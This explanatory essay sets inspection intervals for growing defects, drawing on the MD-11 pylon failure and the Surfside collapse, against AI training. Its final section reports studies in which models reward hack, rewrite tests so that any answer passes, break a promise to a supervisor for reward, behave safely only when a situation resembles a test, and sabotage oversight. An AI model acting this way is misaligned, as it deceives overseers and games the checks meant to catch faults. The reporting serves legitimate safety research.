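The first detailed inspection of the lugs was one of the MD-11's mandatory airworthiness limitations and, unlike the regular visual checks, required advanced nondestructive methods. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to allow later first inspections for 104 MD-11 parts, including the lugs (Konopka dates the request to 2015). According to the Associated Press, Boeing wanted to help airlines combine more major maintenance tasks and keep aircraft out of service for less time (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*).

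Boeing proposed 29,260 flights for the lugs, based on a fatigue life calculated for the aircraft's original certification. The FAA's review was also supposed to consider service experience, including reports from Boeing's safety process. But that process had recorded only two of the broken races and judged them harmless. The FAA approved the change.

At least five races had already broken, all on aircraft with fewer than 14,000 flights. Funk says Boeing knew of seven by then, while Aviation Week says seven were reported to Boeing over the whole period. On either count, Boeing had enough evidence to question a calculation that allowed the first detailed inspection to wait until 29,260 flights. That was nearly five times the number of flights made by the aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007.

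The aircraft of Flight 2976 crashed after 21,043 flights. The original rule would have required an inspection at 19,900 flights, 1,143 flights earlier. That inspection might not have prevented the accident, because inspectors could have found the cracks only if they had grown to a detectable size. Nobody has established when the lugs began to crack or how large the cracks were at that point. The original threshold was also too late for the lug that had cracked by 6,058 flights, less than a third of the threshold.

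Both thresholds probably came from calculations that assumed an intact bearing. The half-life rule could not have corrected for a broken race, because it provides only a factor of two. If a broken race doubled the stress at one edge of a lug, a crack there would grow eight times as fast by the worked example's growth law. The engineers needed either a separate calculation for a lug with a broken race or a limit on the life of the race.

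The way the parts were classified made this gap easier to overlook. Rohr, which supplied the pylon, had classed the lugs as principal structural elements, parts whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, but not the bearing. An FAA witness told the hearing that the bearing should have been classed the same way because its failure could make the lugs less resistant to fatigue, according to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*. The bearing was originally considered unimportant because its failure would not directly release the engine, but that reasoning left out fatigue in the lugs on flights after the bearing failed.

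### What Boeing, UPS and the FAA told the hearing

The NTSB questioned all three organisations on 19 and 20 May 2026. Scott Hirsch, Boeing's senior director of fleet operations, could not explain why the company had sent only some of the failures through its formal process. He said he did not know how staff had evaluated them, but that Boeing would now report all such cases. In a written submission in July, Boeing said it had judged the problem on the information available at the time and had recommended better inspections, and that operators are responsible for their own maintenance programmes.

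UPS said it had relied on Boeing. David Springer, its senior director of engineering, testified that Boeing's letters made the problem "sound almost benign" and did not mention damage to the lugs. UPS had reviewed both letters and decided it did not need to change its maintenance programme. Boeing had put the improved inspection in the maintenance manual, which tells mechanics how to do a task, but never in the planning document that airlines use to decide which tasks to schedule. ST Engineering, which maintained the aircraft, said UPS had asked its mechanics to check the area for corrosion but not for a failed bearing.

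UPS also argued that a visual inspection would not necessarily have revealed the broken race. In its submission, summarised in Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026), UPS said that races could break without visibly moving and that the aircraft's records showed no sign of movement. At the hearing, UPS said it could have inspected the bearings every day without detecting a failure, according to the radio station Z93 Country (2026). Homendy ruled the question speculative. UPS's claim may be true of this aircraft, but it is too strong as a general rule, because operators had found ten broken races before the crash and UPS found three more after it.

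The FAA said it had not known how serious the problem was. Melanie Violette, one of its safety advisers, testified that the information Boeing passed through the joint safety process did not include the 2007 crack in the lug. If it had, she said, the decision "might very well have been different". Another FAA witness said the agency relies on the applicant for the data behind a request to change an inspection threshold. This arrangement is weak when the applicant has already misjudged the problem. The FAA held at least one report that Boeing apparently did not recognise as describing a broken race, but a reviewer who looked only at Boeing's application would not have seen it.

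Boeing's misjudgement seems to have done the most damage, since it had the fullest information and its conclusion shaped what UPS and the FAA did. UPS can reasonably argue that the letters left out the most important fact. But one of the early failures was on its own aircraft, so it could have asked more questions about the mount. Quartz (2026) reports that many mechanics and other key staff did not know about Boeing's warnings.

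UPS and the FAA also disagreed about whether the mount had been fail-safe. A UPS representative suggested that the accident had proved it was not. Todd Martin, an FAA manager, replied that fail-safe means only that if one element fails, the other can carry limit load, the highest load expected in service. The lugs might meet that definition when both are sound. The fuller definition of Tiffany and colleagues requires a structure to keep its strength for a safe period whenever one load path fails, even if the other is already cracked. UPS had the better argument under that definition, which is also more useful for setting inspections.

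### A fixed life for the bearing

The FAA grounded the MD-11 four days after the crash and soon extended the order to the similar DC-10. UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s, found broken races on three and retired the whole fleet. In May 2026 the FAA let other operators resume flights with new bearings and more frequent inspections of the mounts. FedEx began flying its MD-11s again that month.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing now accepts that the bearing is a principal structural element. WDRB reports that Boeing has not reclassified it, while STAT Times' *NTSB hearing reveals prior warnings before fatal UPS MD-11 crash* (2026) reports that Boeing has decided it is one.

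Operators must now replace the bearing every 4,000 flights, whatever its condition. This safe-life limit suits a part that may break without visible signs. The earliest recorded failure was at 6,058 flights, about one and a half times the new limit. That would be a thin margin for the old bearing compared with the scatter factors used elsewhere in aviation. The replacement should last longer if, like the 2008 redesign, it has no groove. The extra lug inspections are still needed in case a bearing breaks early.

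## Surfside: corrosion in a building that was too weak from the start

Inspection intervals based on crack growth assume that a part was strong enough when new. Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats on the beach at Surfside, Florida, was too weak from the start. Its middle and east parts collapsed shortly after 1 a.m. on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, investigated the collapse and presented its technical findings in June 2026. According to NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026), long-term corrosion was most likely the last factor in the collapse, but faults in design and construction had removed most of the safety margin before anyone moved in.

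### How steel corrodes inside concrete

Concrete is weak in tension, so builders cast steel bars into it. Sound concrete is strongly alkaline, which causes the steel to form a thin oxide film that almost stops rusting. Near the sea, water carries salt into the concrete. Once enough chloride from the salt reaches a bar, the film breaks down and the steel rusts wherever it has water and oxygen. Rust takes up several times as much space as the steel it replaces, so it pushes outwards and cracks the cover, the concrete between the bar and the surface. The cracks then let in more salt water.

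Engineers usually divide this process into two stages. In the first, chloride moves through the cover and the steel is still sound. In uncracked concrete it spreads by diffusion, and the time to onset is

*t* = *x*²/(4*Dz*²).

Here *x* is the depth of cover and *D* measures how easily chloride moves through the concrete. The number *z* depends on how salty the surface is and how much chloride the steel can tolerate. Because the depth is squared, salt that takes 6 years to get through ¾ inch of cover takes about 43 years to get through 2 inches.

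In the second stage the bar loses metal. If corrosion removes 0.02 mm a year from the surface of a 16 mm bar, the bar loses about 12% of its cross-section in 25 years. The concrete cover often cracks before the bar has lost a tenth of a millimetre, so visible cracks can warn of corrosion long before the bar loses much strength.

Both stages went differently at Champlain Towers South. Porous concrete, leaking cracks and ineffective waterproofing let salt water reach the steel sooner, and signs of corrosion appeared within about 15 years. Tiles and later paving hid the top of the slab, where cracks over corroding top bars would have shown.

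### How a column punches through a slab

The building was a flat-plate structure, in which most of the concrete slabs rest directly on columns without beams. A loaded slab bends down around each column and cracks diagonally inside. If a crack becomes too wide to transmit the load, the connection fails and the slab can slide down the column. Engineers call this punching shear because the column appears to have punched through the slab.

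The traditional US formula for the strength of a connection at a square column, in pounds and inches, is

*V* = 4√*f*<sub>c</sub> × *b*<sub>0</sub>*d*,

where *f*<sub>c</sub> is the compressive strength of the concrete. The depth *d* runs from the underside of the slab to the top steel, and *b*<sub>0</sub> is the length of a line drawn around the column at a distance of *d*/2.

For a 9-inch slab on a 16-inch square column, with concrete of 4,000 pounds per square inch and ¾ inch of cover, *d* is about 7.6 inches and the connection can carry about 181,000 pounds. With 2 inches of cover, *d* falls to 6.35 inches and the strength to about 144,000 pounds. Placing the bars 1¼ inches too low therefore reduces the strength by a fifth, although by the diffusion formula corrosion would take seven times as long to begin.

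This formula leaves out the amount of steel over the column. European codes use critical shear crack theory, which includes it. A slab with less top steel, or with corroded steel, rotates more under the same load, so the diagonal crack opens wider and the connection fails at a lower load.

### What was wrong with the pool deck

The collapse began in the pool deck, a street-level slab beside the tower and above an underground garage. NIST found four kinds of problem there.

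- **Design.** NIST hired a structural design firm to check the original design against the codes of the time. In some places it provided less than half the required strength.
- **Construction.** The top bars lay under about 2 inches of concrete instead of the ¾ inch on the drawings. They were also 20% to 40% further apart near the columns than the drawings required. In one photographed example, only two bars in each direction passed over the column instead of four.
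- **Added load.** Builders put large planters on the deck that were not on the drawings. In 1996 and 1997, after leaks and signs of corrosion, contractors repaired the deck and laid new paving on a bed of sand.
- **Corrosion.** Some of the steel had corroded badly, while other bars had hardly corroded at all. The damage tended to be worse under planters and where salty water collected.

NIST attributes most of the missing margin to the first two problems. The third is troubling for anyone who relies on repairs, because work meant to protect the deck from water also added weight to connections that were already too weak. Contractors removed most of the old tiles during that work, but apparently nobody recognised that the slab was understrength.

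### How good the evidence is

Investigators examined hundreds of pieces of steel from the wreckage, searched 40 years of records and considered two dozen ways the collapse could have started. They also interviewed witnesses and used photographs and security video to establish the order of events.

A university laboratory measured the strength of the connections by building eight full-scale replicas, each with part of a column and a piece of slab 10½ feet square. It used stone from the source that had probably supplied the original builders. The researchers corroded the top steel in some replicas to a chosen degree with a saltwater bath and electrodes. Eight hydraulic jacks then loaded each slab until it failed. The tests, like earlier published ones, showed that moderate corrosion can significantly weaken a connection.

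NIST combined these results with computer models of the whole deck. Investigators used the models to calculate the load on each connection and the slab's rotation there, allowing for corrosion, shrinkage and the slow deformation of concrete under load. They then compared the calculated values with the strength predicted by critical shear crack theory.

The evidence for faulty design and construction is very strong because it comes from drawings and direct measurements. The evidence for corrosion as the last factor is weaker. Investigators recovered few bars from the most critical connections and had to rely partly on moderately to badly corroded ones nearby. They also reasoned by elimination. The design faults and added loads alone could not explain why the deck survived until 2021, and NIST found no sudden event that might have triggered the failure.

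One suspected cause was the construction of 87 Park, a neighbouring tower, where workers had driven steel piles about 9 feet from the garage wall. Residents felt the vibrations, but NIST concluded from ground measurements and computer models that they were too small to damage the critical connections. It also ruled out sinkholes, foundation failure, storms and the roof repairs under way at the time.

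Concrete loaded close to its limit can also fail after a delay, without any increase in load. NIST thinks this may have affected when the building finally collapsed, but that it cannot explain a delay of decades. Corrosion remains the most plausible explanation, though its exact share of the damage is uncertain.

NIST has not yet published its final report, which will contain the full analysis and recommendations for codes and practice. It planned to release a draft in 2025 but postponed it to 2026.

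### The last three weeks

The first connection failed in early June, about three weeks before the tower fell, and a second failed about two weeks later. The slab around them sagged, probably by an inch or two, but stayed up because it could still pass its load to neighbouring columns. Witnesses noticed several signs of this movement.

| Time before the tower fell | What witnesses saw or heard |
|---|---|
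| About 3 weeks | A long crack in a planter wall; a nearby gate jammed after one side dropped by less than half an inch |
| About 1 week | The gate jammed again, with a drop of about an inch; garage leaks dried up and water ran down all four sides of one column instead |
| 17 hours | A gap between a planter and the deck, still there six hours later |
| 9 hours | A leak from a crack in the garage ceiling, with one side of the crack lower than the other |
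| 3 hours | The same leak pouring like a tap |
| 8 to 9 minutes | Crackling sounds |
| 6 minutes | Street-level parking collapsing or already in the garage |
| 4 to 5 minutes | The pool deck falling, bay by bay, towards the tower |

A photograph taken 14 months before the first sign shows the same planter undamaged, so the crack was fairly new. The water was probably the most informative clue. It was flowing along a new route because the slab had changed shape, and the witness said the flow increased every day.

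The neighbouring connections served as a backup load path, but they had the same weaknesses as the two that failed first. They held for a while, much as the second lug on an MD-11 might after the first one breaks, and then failed under the extra load.

Everyone in the tower could have survived if only the deck had collapsed. When the deck broke away, it tore concrete out of two joints at the foot of the tower, each supporting a column that carried 13 storeys. The concrete in these joints was weaker than in the columns above and below, and most of the joint had no steel ties to stop the vertical bars from buckling. The university built two replicas of the joint, loaded the column with 650,000 pounds and broke the deck away. The joint lost strength and the bars buckled.

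From there the collapse spread through the middle part of the tower, which pulled the east part sideways until its lower columns gave way. The west part survived because a concrete wall stopped the collapse along part of the boundary, as a strap stops a crack in an aircraft's skin, and elsewhere the slabs tore apart before punching failures could spread to the next columns.

### A growing defect and a missing margin

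A growing defect weakens a structure over time, so an inspector can compare its condition with an earlier one. A missing safety margin exists from the start and may not change, so this comparison may not reveal it. The bars in the pool deck, for example, were as far out of position in 1981 as in 2021.

Suppose two slab connections each carry a load of 100 units. One has a strength of 200 and the other, because of bad design, only 110. Corrosion then reduces both strengths by 10%. The first still has a strength of 180, but the second is down to 99 and fails. An inspector would find the same amount of rust in each and might reasonably give them the same rating.

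In damage-tolerance terms, the inspector is using the wrong critical size. The sound connection could lose half its strength before failing, but the weak one could lose only 9%. Inspecting more often would not correct this, because the inspector would still be comparing the rust with the limit for the sound connection.

Long service is also poor evidence of a safety margin. Forty years of ordinary use amounts to a proof test at ordinary load. It shows that the structure could carry that load at the time, but not whether the connection could have carried twice as much or only 1% more.

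Miami-Dade County, which includes Surfside, still advises engineers in its inspection guidelines that there is generally "little need to verify the original design", because a building that continues to perform well has been "time tested" (Miami-Dade County, 2025). The guidelines make exceptions for obvious overloading, serious deterioration and changes in load. Champlain Towers South had some of each, but an engineer would have had to compare the deck with the original drawings to learn that the planters had been added. The county has since added a warning about deck slabs, where owners often add weight.

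### What a strength check or a trained eye could have found

A strength check of the pool deck would very probably have exposed the problem at any time in the building's life. An engineer could have calculated from the drawings alone that some connections were designed with less than half the required punching strength. Finding the misplaced bars would have taken more work, such as scanning the slab with radar or opening it up near a few columns. The best opportunity was probably in 1996, when the association was about to repave the deck and had good reason to ask how much weight it could bear.

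Requiring a full check of every old building would cost a lot. It would also produce many false alarms, because codes become stricter and many buildings that fall short of today's are not dangerous. But the pool deck failed the codes of its own time. A narrower rule could require engineers to check slab-column connections in garages and decks against the original code, using the loads actually present. These connections deserve the effort more than most parts of a building because punching can happen suddenly and spread.

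A trained observer could also have helped in June 2021, although much of this is hindsight, since a cracked planter or a jammed gate has many harmless explanations. An engineer who connected these signs with the water running down a nearby column would have had good reason to check the garage ceiling, where the slab had sagged. The owners could then have propped up the deck and moved people out of the tower.

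Scheduled inspections would almost certainly have missed this period. If an engineer inspects a building every ten years, a visit has about a 0.6% chance of falling within a particular three-week period. Someone who used the building every day had to notice the change and report it to someone who understood it. In the engineers' forum discussion *NIST Releases Technical Findings on What Caused the 2021 Partial Collapse*, Winkler (2026) says that residents cannot be expected to interpret such signs and asks how they might act as "eyes and ears".

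Even an expert can miss damage while inspecting another part of the building. According to Dezeen's *Report on collapsed Miami building warned of "abundant cracking" in its concrete*, Surfside's building official was on the roof inspecting the repairs 14 hours before the collapse. By then, a gap had opened between the planter and the pool deck below.

### The 40-year rule and the 2018 survey

Miami-Dade County had required inspections of old buildings long before the disaster. On 5 August 1974, a building leased by the federal Drug Enforcement Administration collapsed in Miami, killing seven people and injuring 16 (Miami Realtors, *Miami Dade County Building Recertification for Building Owners*, 2022). The county responded with a recertification programme that required an engineer or architect to inspect a building at 40 years and every ten years after that.

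Champlain Towers South was due for recertification in 2021, and its owners started early by hiring the engineer Frank Morabito in 2018. His firm inspected about 68 of the 136 flats, along with the roof, garage and pool area (Morabito Consultants, *Structural Field Survey Report*, 2018). He found "abundant concrete cracking and spalling" (The Real Deal, *Engineer raised red flags more than 2 years before Surfside condo collapsed*, 2021) and reported that failed waterproofing was causing major structural damage below the pool deck. He warned that without new waterproofing the deterioration would "expand exponentially" (NWPB, *2018 Report Found Florida Condo Had 'Major Structural Damage' Before It Collapsed*).

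Morabito also called the flat slab a "major error" in the original design because water could not drain off it. The flat slab contributed to the corrosion, but a different fault made the deck so weak. The Miami Herald noted that he did not specifically say the building was at risk of collapse.

The survey found the damage, gave the cause and recommended repairs almost three years before the collapse, as a deterioration survey should. But the owners did not send the concrete repairs out to bid until June 2021, the month the first connection failed, according to NBC Miami's *2018 Engineering Report Found ‘Major Structural Damage’ In Now-Collapsed Condo*.

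### Milestone inspections since 2022

Florida's legislature unanimously passed a statewide inspection law in May 2022, according to the Florida Building Commission's *Final Commission Report on Milestone Inspections*. It applies to condominiums and cooperatives of three storeys or more. The first inspection, called a milestone inspection, was originally due at 25 years within three miles of the coast and at 30 years elsewhere, with further inspections every ten years (City of Naples' *Milestone Inspections*). Under this schedule, Champlain Towers South would have been inspected in about 2006 and 2016. Like the two-year limit for bridges, the ten-year interval is a general rule rather than one calculated for each structure.

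Legislators have amended the law three times. In 2023 they set the standard inspection age at 30 years everywhere and let local authorities choose 25 where conditions such as nearby salt water justify it, according to Stearns Weaver Miller's *Milestone Inspections Required by Condominium and Cooperative Associations*. They changed the law again in 2024, and in 2025 they limited it to buildings with at least three habitable storeys. The 2025 amendment also required every local government to set a deadline for starting repairs, according to FAIA's *Milestone Inspections* (2025).

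An inspection has two phases. In the first, an engineer or architect examines the building by eye. The second, which may include testing, is compulsory only if the first reveals "substantial structural deterioration". The current text of the Florida Legislature's *Mandatory structural inspections for condominium and cooperative buildings* (2026) counts cracks, sagging and leaks only if the inspector judges them to be signs of such deterioration. This relies heavily on one person's judgement, but requiring phase two for every cracked building would be unworkable.

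The law also states that the inspection is not meant to determine whether a building complies with the building code. An inspector must still attest to the "adequacy of the structural components", which could justify a strength calculation, but phase one does not require one. If Champlain Towers South were standing today, a milestone inspection would probably find the corrosion Morabito found but could easily miss the weak connections.

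The law now requires repairs to begin within 365 days of a phase two report. If this rule had applied then, and Morabito's survey had counted as such a report, the owners would have had to start work by October 2019, about 20 months before the collapse. New waterproofing might have slowed the corrosion, and a contractor might have noticed the misplaced steel. But the earlier repairs had added weight without fixing the weakness, so a second round might have done the same.

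### Compliance and cost

The first statewide figures appeared in July 2026, in OPPAGA's *Milestone Inspection Reporting Data* (2026), from the Florida legislature's research office.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one inspections required | 8,777 | 2,880 |
| Phase one completed | 6,952 (79%) | 1,784 (62%) |
| Phase two inspections required | 1,899 | 636 |
| Phase two completed | 1,301 (69%) | 274 (43%) |
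| Local jurisdictions that reported | 71% | 64% |

About 2,900 required phase one inspections, a quarter of the total, were therefore outstanding. Some of the delay was lawful, because officials granted 1,587 extensions, often when owners could not find an engineer or the engineer was too busy. The true number could be higher, since more than a quarter of jurisdictions sent no figures.

Inspectors are finding more damage than expected. The *Interim Report* prepared for the state estimated from older inspections that about 12% of buildings would need phase two. The phase two inspections reported for the two years equaled 29% of completed phase one inspections. The comparison is rough because some large counties combine the phases and report a phase two inspection whenever a building needs repairs.

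Officials listed 54 buildings as unsafe or uninhabitable. They said that five had been vacated, and the city of Aventura did not respond about its 19, although an insurance broker quoted in *2,900 Required Condo Inspections Were Never Completed, Florida Report Finds* (Rabb, 2026) was puzzled that all 54 were still occupied. The law does not define "unsafe" or "uninhabitable", so the listed buildings were not all necessarily close to collapse. The examples include corroded structural parts in one building and failed sealant on a walkway in another.

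The average repair permit was for about $337,000 in 2024 and $496,000 in 2025, and the largest was for $30 million. A few very expensive jobs raise these averages. In 2024 about half of the permits with a recorded value were for $50,000 or less.

Most of the argument about cost concerns reserves, the money associations save for future repairs. CAI's *Florida Legislature Passes Comprehensive Condo Safety Legislation* reports that the 2022 law required associations to study how much they would need and ended owners' right to opt out of funding reserves for structural parts. CAI is a trade body that had recommended both measures. Owners who had paid low fees for years suddenly faced large bills, and some could not easily afford them. In 2025 legislators let owners vote to pause contributions for up to two years after a milestone inspection, so that they could pay for urgent repairs first.

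Postponing the cost also postpones the repair, as it did at Champlain Towers South, though the owners' complaint is understandable. The state does not know how many associations are complying. In May 2026 House budget negotiators asked for a count by 1 December, after regulators had missed several deadlines (Scheckner (2026), in *Budget conference*). A punching-shear calculation for one deck should cost far less than the average repair, but neither the inspections nor the reserve studies have to include one.

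## Whether AI systems have a measurable defect that grows slowly

Engineers can calculate when to inspect a wing for a crack because the crack grows. They could not have done this for the misplaced steel at Surfside, which never changed. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also test their systems repeatedly, during training and after release, but they could calculate when to test only if faults in AI systems grow like cracks. None of the faults discussed here fits that pattern completely. Some unwanted tendencies grow during training, but nobody can yet reliably predict how fast, or say at what level they become unacceptable.

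### Four conditions

To set an inspection interval by the aircraft engineers' method, AI developers would need a quantity that meets four conditions:

1. They can measure it before it does harm.
2. It grows gradually.
3. It follows a known law, so its present size predicts its future size.
4. It has a known critical value, beyond which the system is unsafe.

A fatigue crack in an accessible part of a wing meets all four conditions, though imperfectly. The hidden crack in the Silver Bridge did not meet the first, and corrosion usually does not meet the third because its rate is hard to predict.

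A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Running the model doesn't normally change its weights, so it has no equivalent of metal fatigue. A fault can grow only through further training, a change in the model's surroundings, or a build-up of text that the model draws on, such as a long conversation or stored notes.

### Falling accuracy after release

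Model drift is a fall in a model's accuracy as the data it receives become less like its training data. Suppose a bank uses a fixed model to flag fraudulent card payments. At first the model catches 90% of fraud, but criminals change their methods and the figure falls by one percentage point a month. If the bank needs to catch at least 80%, it has ten months to retrain or replace the model.

The bank in this example has a measurable quantity and set the critical value itself. The measurement comes late, though, because the bank learns about missed fraud only when customers complain. A lender whose model predicts defaults may have to wait years to measure its errors.

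The bank has no growth law for the decline in its catch rate. Its speed depends on what the criminals do, so ten months of steady decline are weak evidence about the eleventh. If a gang finds a trick that the model can't detect, the catch rate could drop ten points in a week. Drift is therefore more like corrosion than fatigue, and the sensible response is similarly to keep measuring, repair when necessary, and learn from experience how often to measure.

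Accuracy is also a poor measure of danger in a general-purpose language model, because the model can do thousands of tasks accurately while behaving in ways its developers don't want.

### The overoptimisation law

Training is easier to compare with fatigue because developers apply it in countable steps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can earn a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

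Early in training, the score and the true quality of the work usually rise together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that they later separate because strong training pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the grader's training data, which the grader scores less reliably. For example, a grader that learned to associate good answers with long ones may reward length.

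Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this separation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, a model that scores answers, and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones.

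They measured the amount of training by its effect, using the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This number expresses how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. If the starting model gave a certain answer once in 100 attempts and the trained model always gives it, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

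*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at

*d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>

and is back at its starting level when *d* is e (about 2.7) times as large. The table uses illustrative constants, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| KL divergence | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
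| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

In 2022 this formula was the closest equivalent in AI to the Paris law for cracks. Both are fits to data, with constants that vary from case to case. In the experiments, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so developers could in principle convert the value of *d* at the peak into a number of steps. The peak also came at almost the same KL divergence for language models of two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters (weights).

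In best-of-*n* sampling, a computer generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues chose a related formula for this method using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Further training stops helping at the peak, but the model does not suddenly fail there, as a part does at its critical crack size. In the table, the true score stays within 8% of its peak between KL divergences of 9 and 40. The peak also doesn't show where the model becomes dangerous. Developers need the true score to find the peak. The gold model supplied that score in the experiment, but nobody has it in ordinary training, and the proxy score keeps rising past the peak.

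KL divergence is also a weaker measure than the stress intensity factor because its values aren't comparable across training methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for a similar effect. Gao and colleagues also warn that a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. If training made a harmful action 100 times as common, raising its rate from 1 in 10,000 answers to 1 in 100, and changed nothing else, the KL divergence would be only about 0.04.

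Later work extended the law without removing these limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their theory, developers should let the KL divergence grow to about

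log(*pM*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Going further risks overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm, more data buys little extra room. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 to the budget, and going from 1,000 to 300,000 adds 5.7.

This budget is the closest of these results to a critical value. The scaling law fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very well. But the proven upper and lower bounds leave the budget uncertain by at least a factor of about two, and *p* is a theoretical simplification that developers can't readily measure. The budget is a guide to getting the most out of a reward model, and a developer could stay within it and still produce a model with a rare, serious fault.

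### Reward-seeking in successive versions of o3

AI developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at particular points in its training, and can test them later. An engineer can't re-examine a metal part as it was five years ago, and has to infer how a crack looked then from any marks it left on the fracture surface.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model. The checkpoints came from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to measure reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader's preferences. A reward-seeking model may do exactly what its developers want for as long as the grader rewards it, so ordinary tests can't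 detect the tendency. Their method had three steps:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

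In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks in code. The pull towards the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, increased between the early and late checkpoints. The results changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or set either of them against European law. This is good evidence that the model was not simply becoming more responsive to documents in general.

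However, the increase was clear on only two of the four main tests. It was mixed on the other two, one of which used realistic programming exercises. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, it usually identified that authority, but it did poorly on three of four tests with a model trained to please users.

Reward-seeking in o3 therefore meets the first condition and, on some tests, appears to meet the second. It has no known growth law, and four checkpoints are too few to choose between rival formulas. Early crack researchers had the same problem with small sets of tests. Højmark and colleagues mainly use log-odds, because a percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to move. In log-odds, the difference in the promise test grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. Whether growth looks steady or accelerating can depend on the unit chosen, a problem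 that doesn't arise with a crack measured in millimetres.

No critical value is known either. A difference of 78 points is worrying, but nobody knows how large a difference on this test would correspond to serious harm in use.

Other models may not follow the same pattern. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The amount or kind of training may explain the difference, but for now the o3 result is evidence about one training run.

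Two other studies support the broader point that unwanted behaviour can build up during training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or bad health, legal or car-maintenance advice. As training went on, the models gave more malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. Later checkpoints also became less coherent, so the end of the growth curve is hard to interpret. In a separate experiment, reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to general malice.

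Developers can easily miss a growing defect in an AI system. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only when the situation resembled a test. In some cases the normal performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common.

Unlike cracks, these faults can shrink. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 200 harmless examples, which removed the misalignment they could measure. Repair therefore takes little training, but the size of a fault at one checkpoint is not a lower limit on its size at the next.

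### Hacking that spreads within 100 steps

Other experiments produced much faster growth. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple setting in which reward hacking can be measured exactly. The model must combine a given set of numbers to reach a target. It writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can solve the problem, or it can rewrite the test so that any answer passes. The training score depends only on the test, but the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

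They first trained several small models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them (fewer than 200). The researchers had kept every example that passed the test, as is common practice, so the successful cheats remained in the training data. They then applied reinforcement learning.

At the start of reinforcement learning, the models almost never cheated. Those that learned to cheat did so within 100 steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights after a batch of problems. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Without the contaminated examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, even after training on those examples.

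The contaminated examples acted somewhat like a starting crack. In a further experiment, the researchers trained three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models with more contamination began to cheat sooner. But contamination also affected the level at which cheating settled, whereas a starting crack has no effect on the critical size. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating levelled off at about 19% with 5% contamination and at about 50% with more.

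*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even faster case. A small model trained on mathematics problems with a loophole exploited the loophole to reach a score near 0.9 within about 50 steps. Its true performance fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data.

Whether such growth counts as sudden depends partly on how often the model is tested. Fifty steps is a small part of some training runs, and a developer who tested only the finished model would miss the growth. These models are also small and the loopholes are easy to exploit, so hacking may take longer to spread in a large model trained on many kinds of tasks. Still, anyone relying on the o3 results alone would overestimate how much time developers have.

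Reward hacking can also lead to other faults. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and others in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on dissimilar prompts. If the hacking spreads quickly, a developer may have little time to notice the other faults.

### Signals inside the model

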